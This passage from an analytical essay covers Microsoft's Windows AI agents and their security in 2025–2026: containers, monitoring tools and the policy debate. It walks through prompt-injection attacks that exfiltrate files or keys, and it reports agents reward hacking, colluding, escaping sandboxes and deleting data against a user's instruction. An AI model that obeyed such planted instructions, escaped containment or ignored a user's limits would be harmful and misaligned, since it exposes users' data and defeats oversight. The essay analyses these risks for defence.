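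A second flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes how one click on a genuine Microsoft link could start an attack that stole personal data, without plugins or further action by the user. The link carried instructions into Copilot, so the attacker did not need to plant a document. BeyondMachines reports that the attack could continue after the user closed the Copilot session. Varonis said the attack evaded detection, so a lack of known victims would be weak evidence that nobody had used it.

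Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. Between those dates, Microsoft gave Copilot Actions to its first testers. EchoLeak and Reprompt both got past safeguards in products that Microsoft had already put on general release, though neither was a flaw in Copilot Actions or its workspace.

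## What Microsoft changed in 2026

In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that Microsoft was rethinking how it had put AI into Windows 11. Unnamed people who knew the company's plans said it was reviewing the Copilot features in apps such as Notepad and Paint, and might remove some of them or keep them without the Copilot name. They said Microsoft had also paused work on new Copilot buttons for the apps that come with Windows. Recall was under review too. The sources said Microsoft believed the current version had failed and was looking for a way to rework the idea, possibly under a different name.

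The same sources said that work on the agent workspace was continuing as planned, because Microsoft wanted Windows to keep up with other operating systems that were adding tools for AI developers. Microsoft had not changed its plans for agents, the subject of the post that set off the backlash, even though the headline presented the news as a win for readers. For the rest of the year, it cut back visible AI features while it kept building the ones that agents would need.

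### Fewer Copilot buttons

Davuluri confirmed part of the report on 20 March in a letter to Windows Insiders, Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026). Tom's Hardware had complained in November that he offered no specific changes or dates. This time he listed seven changes that testers would start to see by the end of April, and a longer plan for the year. Users would be able to move the taskbar to the top or sides of the screen, pause updates for as long as they needed and shut down a PC without installing them. He also promised faster right-click menus and searches. TechRadar had named the taskbar, the right-click menu and search among the things people wanted fixed first.

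Davuluri promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", meaning the buttons and menus that open the assistant. Microsoft would start with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots. He did not mention Recall, agents or the requirement to have a Microsoft account.

He reported on progress on 31 July, in Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026).

| Promise of 20 March | Position on 31 July |
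|---|---|
| Taskbar on any side of the screen | In testing since May |
| Fewer Copilot entry points | Microsoft had begun "simplifying AI", starting with built-in apps |
| More control over updates | In testing since April |
| Faster, more dependable File Explorer | Several improvements in testing, more to come |
| Quieter widgets | In testing since May |
| Simpler Windows Insider Program | Changed in April |

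Microsoft had started on everything in the list, but many of the improvements had reached only testers. Davuluri wrote that they would begin to reach other Windows 11 users in the autumn, and conceded that there was more to do, "especially in getting these improvements to all customers". He also described a change that Microsoft had not promised in March, a search box without promotional content in its web results. This dealt with one of the complaints about advertising. He did not say how many Copilot buttons Microsoft had removed.

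In some places Microsoft removed the Copilot name but kept the AI. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* (2026), it replaced the Copilot label in Notepad with "Writing Tools". That may satisfy people who were tired of seeing Copilot everywhere, but not those who wanted a text editor without AI.

On 17 April, four weeks after Davuluri's letter, Microsoft added agents to the taskbar in a version of Windows in Release Preview, the last stage of testing before general release. Pureinfotech expected a wider rollout with the May security update. Microsoft had shown the feature at Ignite the previous November. Researcher was the first agent available, and Microsoft also gave other companies a way to add their own.

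The taskbar agents and Davuluri's letter conflict less than they seem to, because the agents were off by default and people who ignored them would see the same taskbar as before. Pureinfotech described Microsoft as taking AI out of apps where it felt intrusive and concentrating it in parts of Windows that developers could build on. Making the agents optional gave critics some of what they had asked for, since a feature people have to turn on is much less annoying than a button they can't remove. It did nothing about hijacking, which Microsoft addressed separately.

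### How Microsoft Execution Containers limit an agent

Microsoft presented its main security change of the year, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), at Build on 2 June and made it generally available on 7 October. A container is a restricted environment in which the operating system controls what a program can access. Microsoft argued in June that agents need containers because they often write new code for each request, and that this code should not run with all of the user's permissions.

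A developer or an IT administrator first writes a policy listing the files and network destinations the agent can use. Origin, which analyzed the preview's code, found that a policy could make some folders read-only, allow reading and writing in others, and deny access to others. Developers write the policy in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. In a sample, Microsoft gave a program read-only access to a developer's tools and full access to temporary files, turned off outgoing network connections, and set a 30-second time limit.

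Suppose an agent writes a script to resize the photos in one folder. Without a container, the script could open any file the user can. With MXC, the agent's software starts the script in a container that matches the policy, and Windows blocks any attempt to open another folder or contact a server not on the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post about the October release, says that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." The agent therefore cannot edit the policy or give itself more access.

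Microsoft's example in that post is a programming agent asked to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's code and use the tools that build and test it. To understand how the new code will fit in, it may also need to read the live server's configuration, the settings that determine how the site runs, but it doesn't need to change them. Without a container, the agent might decide that changing those settings is the quickest way to finish the job, and take the site down. With MXC, the developer makes the site's code writable and the server configuration read-only, so any attempt by the agent to change the configuration fails, regardless of its reasoning.

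An MXC policy can restrict an agent much more tightly than the first preview of Copilot Actions did, because it can name a single folder and a single server. For these limits, fixed rules rather than the language model decide what the agent can do.

MXC offers containers of different strengths. Process isolation restricts a single program within the user's session and is fast enough for a programming agent that runs many short commands. Session isolation gives an agent its own account and session, much as the agent workspace does. However, Microsoft wrote in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for someone to use. Such sessions would not suit Copilot Actions, which works by looking at a screen and clicking on it.

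Companies can also run an agent on a separate computer in Microsoft's cloud, so that an attacker who takes over the agent gets a disposable machine. Microsoft also planned to add lightweight virtual machines, citing research showing that language models were becoming able to escape from sandboxes, but these were still a future option in October.

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists the agents and tools that worked with MXC at its release, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Most of these are for programmers. Microsoft expected later support from others, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity and Manus, the agent that had built websites from local files in Microsoft's 2025 preview. Neither list includes the Copilot app that comes with Windows, which is separate from GitHub Copilot,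 but the second list was incomplete.

The list does not show how much of each agent runs in a container. Developers can contain the whole agent or only parts of it, such as the code the model writes or the tools it calls. Microsoft's developer page *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a programming agent that runs in the user's session while its tools and code "can run inside containers". Two agents that both support MXC could therefore leave very different amounts of the user's data exposed.

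At the October launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called agents without MXC a "nonstarter". Nvidia has a stake in MXC's success, because it makes chips for the new Windows PCs and has built its own agent software on MXC. According to Origin, the preview's documentation warned that no MXC profiles should "be treated as security boundaries currently". That warning may no longer apply to the October version, but Origin examined only how Microsoft had built the containers, not whether they could withstand an attack.

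Flaws in Windows are another risk, since process and session isolation both depend on it. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) cites a Dark Reading report that Microsoft's monthly security update fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in November, up from fewer than 100 in March. The jump suggests that Microsoft's software contained many unreported flaws, and some of them may have allowed escape from a container. However, the updates cover many products, and fixing flaws makes software safer in the long run.

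### A hijacked agent inside a container

MXC limits what a hijacked agent can do for an attacker. It does not make a language model better at recognising hidden instructions, so attackers can hijack as many agents as before.

MXC could limit the decorator's agent to the permissions it needs to sort invoices. The first preview lacked such narrow permissions. With those limits, a hidden instruction in an invoice might still disrupt the sorting, but it could not make the agent steal the tax returns.

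The protection weakens once the agent also needs access to Documents and an email service, as it would to send the year's totals to the accountant. The policy restricts which servers the agent can contact, but not who receives its emails or what it attaches to them. A hijacked agent could send the tax returns to the attacker through the same service it uses to write to the accountant. Preventing this would require another rule, such as a fixed list of recipients, enforced by the email software or the tool that connects the agent to it.

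Even Microsoft's website example is open to attack. Server configurations often contain passwords or access keys, and the programming agent has permission to read the configuration and change the site's code. An attacker could hide instructions in a bug report that the agent reads, telling it to copy a key from the configuration into one of the site's pages. If the company then published the page, the attacker could visit the site and collect the key. A careful programmer might notice the key first, and many companies use software that searches code for exposed passwords. But MXC would not stop the agent, because the agent's policy allows every step.

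This is the confused deputy problem again, which no container can solve completely. Containers help most when a task needs few files and network destinations, and least when an assistant has access to someone's email, documents and the open web.

Someone also has to write a narrow policy. The developer of a programming agent can usually guess what it will need, because most of the work happens in one project folder. A company's IT department can do the same for a familiar office task. The decorator is unlikely to write a policy in JSON, and the maker of a general-purpose agent must either allow broad access from the start or have the agent ask for more as it works. Millward reports that an agent blocked by MXC will be able to explain the problem, look for a safe alternative or, where the software supports it, ask a user or administrator to act. Those requests add to the prompts that people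 may approve out of habit.

A better use of MXC might be to enforce a plan the user has approved. Before opening any invoices, the agent would propose to work only in Downloads, and the user would agree. The software would then apply that limit for the rest of the task, whatever the invoices contained. Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which is some reason to think people would read the plans. Microsoft has built a way to enforce limits, but it does not appear to have offered home users a way like this to choose them.

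### Agents as insiders

In October Microsoft began to describe agents as "insiders", the word security teams use for employees and others who already have access to an organisation's systems. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), by the Microsoft vice president in charge of identity and network access, introduced new features on 19 October for companies that wanted to contain the risk from agents. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the features assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to step in. The features are part of Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large organisations, and Project Perception, a security system in which AI agents defend a company's network.

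The comparison with employees fits the confused deputy problem well. It explains why Microsoft wanted to monitor what agents do after they have access, because MXC alone does not cover that.

Press coverage concentrated on a blunter remark. In *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, Microsoft had written that frontier models, the most capable ones, "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Fadilpašić (2026) presented this as a confession in the headline *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, which shortened the sentence but kept its meaning. Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*, was less exact because it applied the words to agents. It was not far off, since Microsoft called agents unpredictable in the same post. But an agent is a model combined with software and permissions, and Microsoft argued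 that companies can use an untrustworthy model fairly safely if they control the rest.

Both headlines also left out Microsoft's reason. The company wrote that models are not "inherently malicious". Developers train them to get results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Models also have little sense of what a particular organisation considers acceptable. According to Microsoft, agents could therefore misbehave, and even collude with one another, without any attacker. This danger differs from prompt injection, which Microsoft warned about in November 2025. Limiting agents' access helps against both, but filters that look for hidden instructions don't stop an agent that misbehaves on its own.

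Microsoft had expressed distrust of agents before its October 2026 statement, although "admits" suggests that it had previously claimed the opposite. On 5 November 2025, five days before Davuluri's "agentic OS" post, it wrote "we do not blindly trust our AI Agents" in *Beware of double agents* (2025). The post said that no agent's access should exceed its role, and that Microsoft did not permit agents in its own environment if it could not monitor them. The October statement was harsher than this post. Microsoft's internal rules were also stricter than the first preview of Copilot Actions, which appeared less than two weeks after the post and did not tailor an agent's access to its task.

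Microsoft's proposed answer to untrustworthy agents includes "Guardian Agents", a part of Project Perception that would check every other agent's actions before they happened. Microsoft describes the system as putting "deterministic controls", meaning fixed rules, on unpredictable AI. Fixed rules can carry out a decision, such as cutting off an agent's access. But the Guardian Agents use AI models to judge which actions are risky, and Microsoft had just argued that no frontier model can be trusted.

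Guardian Agents can still be useful. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers, and a second model that never reads the attacker's document is harder to hijack than one that does. But attackers who adapt have beaten other detectors, so Guardian Agents will probably work best in addition to narrow permissions.

### Finding and blocking agents on work PCs

Many employees had installed agents on their work computers without asking anyone, and companies could not restrict agents they didn't know about. Microsoft addressed this with Agent 365, a service companies use to track their agents. In May it announced that the service would find agents running on Windows PCs, beginning with OpenClaw. CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) reported in June that the feature was in preview. By Ignite in November, according to ThreatRoundup,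 administrators could find 60 types of agent, including Claude Code and Codex, and Microsoft expected to reach 65.

At Ignite, Microsoft (2026) also announced that administrators can use Intune, its service for managing company computers, to list the agents they don't allow. If a PC is running one of them, Intune marks the PC as noncompliant, and another service blocks its access to the company's email, files and other resources. The employee gets instructions for removing the agent, and access returns once it is gone.

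The block applies to the computer's connection to company systems, so the agent can keep running and could still read files that the employee had already saved on the PC. The policy may also miss some agents. In Microsoft's example, administrators identify forbidden programs by their MSI product codes, which belong to one type of Windows installer. Programmers often install agents in other ways, and administrators may need different tools to catch those.

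For agents that a company does allow, Microsoft was adding policies to Intune that set which files and network destinations an MXC container can reach. Employees would not have to write or see the rules. This is probably the best use of MXC so far, because an IT department knows how to write a narrow policy and has a good idea of what its staff need. In October Microsoft had promised these policies "soon", and at Ignite it was rolling them out only for "supported agents".

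In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026), an independent Intune specialist, advised administrators not to plan around the announcements yet. Burgerhout found that almost everything Microsoft had announced for Intune was in preview or private preview, and treated the private previews "as direction" because most customers could not try them. The feature for blocking PCs with unapproved agents was in public preview. Even Microsoft's business customers were only starting to get tools to control agents on Windows, a year after the company first put them there.

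### What home users have

In November 2025 Microsoft said the agent workspace was in private preview, and Copilot Actions for local files was an experiment for Windows Insiders. Windows Central's sources said in January 2026 that work on the workspace was continuing. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a general release of either feature, and both seem to have still been in testing in early December 2026. The agent that prompted the warning about stolen data and malware has therefore probably never reached most of the people it alarmed.

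| Feature | Stage by early December 2026 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace and Copilot Actions for local files | No general release announced | Testers |
| Agents on the taskbar | Final testing in April, wider release expected from May | Mainly Microsoft 365 Copilot customers |
| MXC | Generally available since 7 October | Developers, and people whose agents support it |
| Intune policies for MXC | Rolling out for some agents | Organisations |
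| Blocking PCs that run unapproved agents | Public preview | Organisations |
| Copilot features for files and tasks on the PC | Promised "in the coming months" | Owners of Copilot+ PCs |

Home users get the quieter version of Windows as Microsoft releases it, and a little extra protection. In June, Microsoft wrote that its Defender antivirus software could detect and respond to prompt injection in real time, including for consumers who use it as their main antivirus, but it did not publish a success rate. Defender probably helps against known attacks but, like other detectors, is weaker against attackers who adapt.

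People at home can also benefit from MXC if they install an agent that uses it, such as Codex or OpenClaw. They depend on the developer to choose sensible limits and to contain enough of the agent, and they have no IT department to check those choices. In October and November, Microsoft announced tools for monitoring agents, finding unapproved ones and setting their limits centrally, but these are products for organisations. Home users have the least expertise and the fewest controls, though they have also had the least exposure to Microsoft's own desktop agent.

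At the October event, Davuluri used a new slogan, saying Microsoft was "building the OS for hybrid intelligence" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*). Hybrid intelligence means that Copilot uses models on the PC for some tasks and models in the cloud for others. On Copilot+ PCs, Copilot would be able to draw on a person's files and recent activity. With permission, it would organise files, troubleshoot the computer and carry out longer tasks.

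A year earlier, Microsoft had given Copilot Actions the job of sorting files and carrying out tasks on a PC. The company had been rebuilding Copilot since September, so the new features may be the old agent under another name, or a replacement for it. Microsoft does not appear to have explained whether they will run in the agent workspace, in an MXC container or with the user's own permissions. That choice will determine how much a hidden instruction can reach when someone asks Copilot to tidy a folder of invoices.

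## Should operating-system makers ship agents to consumers yet?

Microsoft wants to offer agents to consumers as optional previews and improve them as it learns. When Copilot Actions reached its first testers in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it would start with "a narrow set of use cases while we optimize model performance and learn". The company called its approach a "responsible rollout", according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Makes Every Windows 11 PC an AI Copilot Hub*.

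Many critics think Microsoft should wait. Rock Paper Shotgun, a gaming site, wrote that "the only way to use these features safely is to not use them", in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sparks Security Fight Over AI Agents*. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* was less absolute, calling containment probably the right direction but warning against making Windows an agentic OS before developers had dealt with agents' safety failures. Signal also belongs among these critics, since Whittaker has demanded an end to "reckless deployment".

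One policy in between is to release agents to organisations first, because they have administrators who set limits and read logs. Microsoft has released most of its controls this way. At Ignite in 2025, for example, it presented Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on cloud computers and lets IT departments govern them through Intune.

A company can also supply containers and leave the agents to others. Home users of Windows had roughly this arrangement in December 2026, when any developer could use MXC and Microsoft's own agent for local files was still in testing. But Microsoft plans to offer its own agent too. In its 7 October announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, it promised that Copilot would "take action on your behalf" with the user's permission. Chen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, reports that any code Copilot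 writes will run in an MXC container, but does not mention a container for its work on the user's existing files.

### The case for releasing a contained agent

People already install agents from other companies. Unless its developer has contained it, such an agent can usually open whatever its user can, including tax returns and browser data. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, customers may feel they can only give agents unrestricted access or block them, and neither option is acceptable. If so, an operating-system maker that refuses to ship a safer agent leaves its customers with the more dangerous ones.

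This argument works only if enough people switch. Suppose that *s* people switch from an uncontained agent to the contained one, and *n* people who had never used an agent start using the contained one. Let *u* be the expected harm per person from an uncontained agent and *c* the expected harm per person from a contained one. The release adds *nc* of harm among new users and removes *s(u − c)* among those who switch, so total harm falls only if *n/s* is less than *u/c − 1*.

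If containment halves the harm per person, the release lowers total harm only if new users are fewer than switchers. If containment removes 90% of the harm, the release lowers total harm as long as it attracts fewer than nine new users for each person who switches. The real numbers are unknown, but Windows has so many users that new users of the agent could easily outnumber switchers. If a million people switch and containment removes 80% of the harm, total harm rises once the agent attracts more than four million new users, which is less than half a percent of the people who use Windows 11.

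The people with the riskiest habits may be the least likely to switch to an agent from Microsoft. Someone who installed OpenClaw because it can do almost anything may not want a more limited agent. It makes more sense to put a container around the one they already have, and Microsoft has done some of this. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft, which then helped build a Windows app that runs the agent within MXC's limits. The app's convenience may also attract new users, but existing users can at least get the protection without giving up the agent they chose.

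The new users also benefit from the agent, and a person who saves several hours a month on paperwork might reasonably accept a small chance of losing files. The formula leaves out those benefits. It tests only the claim that a contained agent makes people safer overall, and an agent that comes with Windows probably would not.

Microsoft also argues that it can learn from a preview. Testers do find bugs, such as the false message that someone else was using the PC. But the main improvement to the first preview, which made Windows prompt the user before an agent opened the known folders, cannot have come from testers' experience, because Microsoft announced it the day after testers began to get the feature. Researchers are best placed to find security flaws, and they can do so before millions of consumers have the product. Beaumont and Hagenah exposed Recall's weaknesses before its planned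 release date. Microsoft could open the agent workspace to researchers, pay them for finding flaws and publish attack rates while the feature stayed in testing.

Another argument for shipping agents now is that adults take risks with their own computers all the time, and Microsoft described this risk more frankly than most companies would. That would be persuasive if the risk fell only on the person who accepted it. But when an administrator turned the feature on, it was on for everyone who used the PC. The decorator's folders also contain the names and addresses of customers, who had no say. Users also need to see the warning before they choose, and the dialog for Copilot Actions didn't mention hijacking or stolen data.

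### The case for waiting

If a company ships an agent that it cannot protect from prompt injection, a known attack, its customers bear the losses. Large firms can employ people to assess that risk, but most home users have never heard of prompt injection, which they would have to understand to judge whether an agent is worth using.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, supports this view. SQL injection, an older attack on website databases, peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of leaks. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software. Agents are in a worse position than websites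 were, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix, whereas SQL injection had one that developers were slow to use.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. HotHardware collected several cases from 2025. Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, destroyed a user's files while trying to move them into a folder that did not exist. A user of Antigravity, another Google programming tool, reported that it deleted the contents of an entire drive. An agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database that its user had told it not to touch. HotHardware argued that such mistakes would matter far more on Windows, which runs on hundreds of millions of PCs.

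Better models will make some of these mistakes less often, but they may also be harder to contain. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which OpenAI's models exploited a vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products, so it is weak evidence about an agent on someone's laptop, but it is a reason not to assume that a container that holds this year's agents will still work next year.

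The weakness of the case for waiting is that the wait has no obvious end. If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, waiting for a solution may mean waiting forever. People also accept other risks that nobody has eliminated. Email providers have not stopped phishing, but hardly anyone thinks they should have withheld email. Those who want Microsoft to wait need to say what result would satisfy them, such as a published rate at which adaptive attacks succeed or a limit on what a hijacked agent can reach. A limit on access is easier to verify because it does not depend on how clever the next attack is.

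### Whether optional features stay optional

Critics also expect agents to become harder to avoid, as some other Windows features have, whatever Microsoft promises at the start. In June 2024 Neowin reported that Microsoft had changed the setup of new Windows 11 PCs so that OneDrive began backing up folders such as Desktop, Documents and Pictures without asking first. Copilot Actions can open those three folders, among others. Windows 10 let people choose between a Microsoft account and a local one, while the normal setup of Windows 11 requires a Microsoft account.

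Microsoft has given users more control over its riskiest AI features. It made Recall opt-in and replaced agents' blanket access to known folders, such as Documents and Downloads, with a separate permission for each agent. Agents on the taskbar are also off by default.

So some optional Windows features have become defaults, but its agents so far have not. They may simply be too new. Microsoft tightened Recall under heavy criticism and changed the folder permissions while only testers had them. If an agent works well and helps sell subscriptions, as OneDrive does, Microsoft will later be tempted to turn it on for everyone. Microsoft could ease much of the worry by promising that neither setup nor an update will ever enable an agent, and that turning one off will remove its account and permissions.

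### What Apple and Google have released

In the autumn of 2026, Apple moved to restrict other companies' agents. On 2 October it announced new controls on Full Disk Access, a permission that lets a Mac app bypass most of the system's privacy protections (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). Apple created the permission for backup programs. In a statement reproduced in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026), Apple complained that some developers used the permission in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It expected the risks to "grow substantially" as agents became more capable.

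Heer connected the announcement to a dispute over Meta's agent, Muse. The journalist Jason Aten had written that Muse uploaded his messages without permission. Heer found Aten's account confusing, and Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who tried to reproduce the upload, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If Johnson is right, even a technology journalist can forget or overlook what one broad permission allows.

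By mid-November the new controls were in the second test version of macOS 27.3, according to AppleInsider's *macOS 27.3 beta 2 lets you limit what AI automation apps can* (2026). Pandey's *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (2026) reported that they include per-app permissions and stronger warnings before users grant Full Disk Access.

People can learn to click through even a stronger warning. Apple found a better approach for some data in macOS 27 (Golden Gate). A program that tried to read another developer's app data used to trigger a prompt. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the system now refuses the request, and users who want to allow it have to find the program in their privacy settings. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes similar protection for a selected group of other apps. That protection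 stopped Terminal, where Mac users type commands and many programming agents run, from opening the folder where Firefox keeps a person's browsing data. But legitimate software can fail too, sometimes without any sign of the reason.

Apple gives its own assistant more access by default. It announced an AI overhaul of Siri in June 2026, according to BGR's *5 New Features That Make macOS 27 Golden Gate A Worthwhile Update*. Heer reports that Golden Gate users must exclude any app they do not want Siri or Apple's other AI features to access. Microsoft chose the opposite default for Copilot Actions.

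Heer doubted that Apple was trying to protect Siri from competition, but worried that companies that control operating systems could cite security as a reason to hold rivals back. The concern is fair. Siri also reads messages from strangers, and hidden instructions in those messages are just as dangerous to its users as to users of a rival assistant.

In January 2026, Google began offering "auto browse", an agent in Chrome, to American subscribers to its paid AI plans. The agent completes tasks on websites and pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps such as purchases. An agent confined to a browser cannot search the user's Documents folder, but it can work in accounts where the user is signed in, which may include email. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that access to email and calendars can be riskier than access to a desktop.

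### Official advice and legal duties

The NCSC post advised security professionals but did not tell companies to withhold agents. David C described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and told developers to plan for an attacker getting direct use of any tool the model can operate. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". David C also warned against products that claim to stop prompt injection entirely.

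The post recommends logging what the model does, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may expose them. This is good advice for a company that runs its own AI service, but it would help less on Windows, where attackers can practise in private.

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, was more cautious about AI browsers, a similar kind of product. In December 2025 it told corporate security chiefs to block them for now. PYMNTS cited Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, as advising that human validation remains the most important safeguard. The experiments with approval prompts make it hard to rely on that safeguard, especially at home.

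Heer thought Apple was doing a job that belonged to lawmakers. European Union lawmakers have done part of that job. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require software sold in the EU from December 2027 to have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. An agent that is off by default seems to meet the rule on settings. The rule on vulnerabilities is harder to apply, because prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. Regulators might treat it as a vulnerability that the law forbids, or as a remaining risk that the maker has to assess and reduce. If they chose the stricter reading, companies might be unable to sell general-purpose agents in the EU.

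The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation when a defective product destroys or corrupts their data, unless they used the data for work. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted their photographs, but a decorator who lost a year of invoices would not. Someone whose tax return leaked would also have no claim if the only harm was the loss of privacy. The directive gives companies a reason to make agents' changes reversible, but less reason to prevent the data theft that Microsoft warned about.

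### Releasing narrower agents first

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to those that person would have. A stranger who sends an invoice has no right to open the recipient's Documents folder or upload files from the PC, so an agent reading the invoice should not have that right either.

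An invoice sorter could follow this rule. Windows would give a model the text of one invoice, with no access to other files or to any website except the service that runs the model. The model would return only a supplier's name and a date. An ordinary program would check that the answer looked like a name and a date, then move the file to a folder in Downloads and record the move so that the user could undo it. Hidden instructions in the invoice could make the model return the wrong name and so send the file to the wrong folder, but however well written, they could not make it steal a passport scan.

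Operating-system makers have a good case for giving consumers agents like this now, because the user does not have to understand prompt injection, write a policy or notice one dangerous request among fifty harmless ones. Microsoft's agent for the Settings app was already close to this design, since it worked from the user's own words and could reverse its changes.

The rule is much harder to apply to the assistant that Microsoft and its competitors want to sell. A user who asks it to read the week's email and handle anything urgent wants it to act on other people's messages, using the user's own files and accounts. If the assistant lost privileges each time it read a message, it could do little more than write summaries and drafts for the user to check, but if it kept them, any sender could try to take it over. A company should keep such an assistant in testing, away from ordinary consumers'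 files, until it can show that the assistant withstands attackers who adapt to its defenses or that a successful attack cannot do serious harm.
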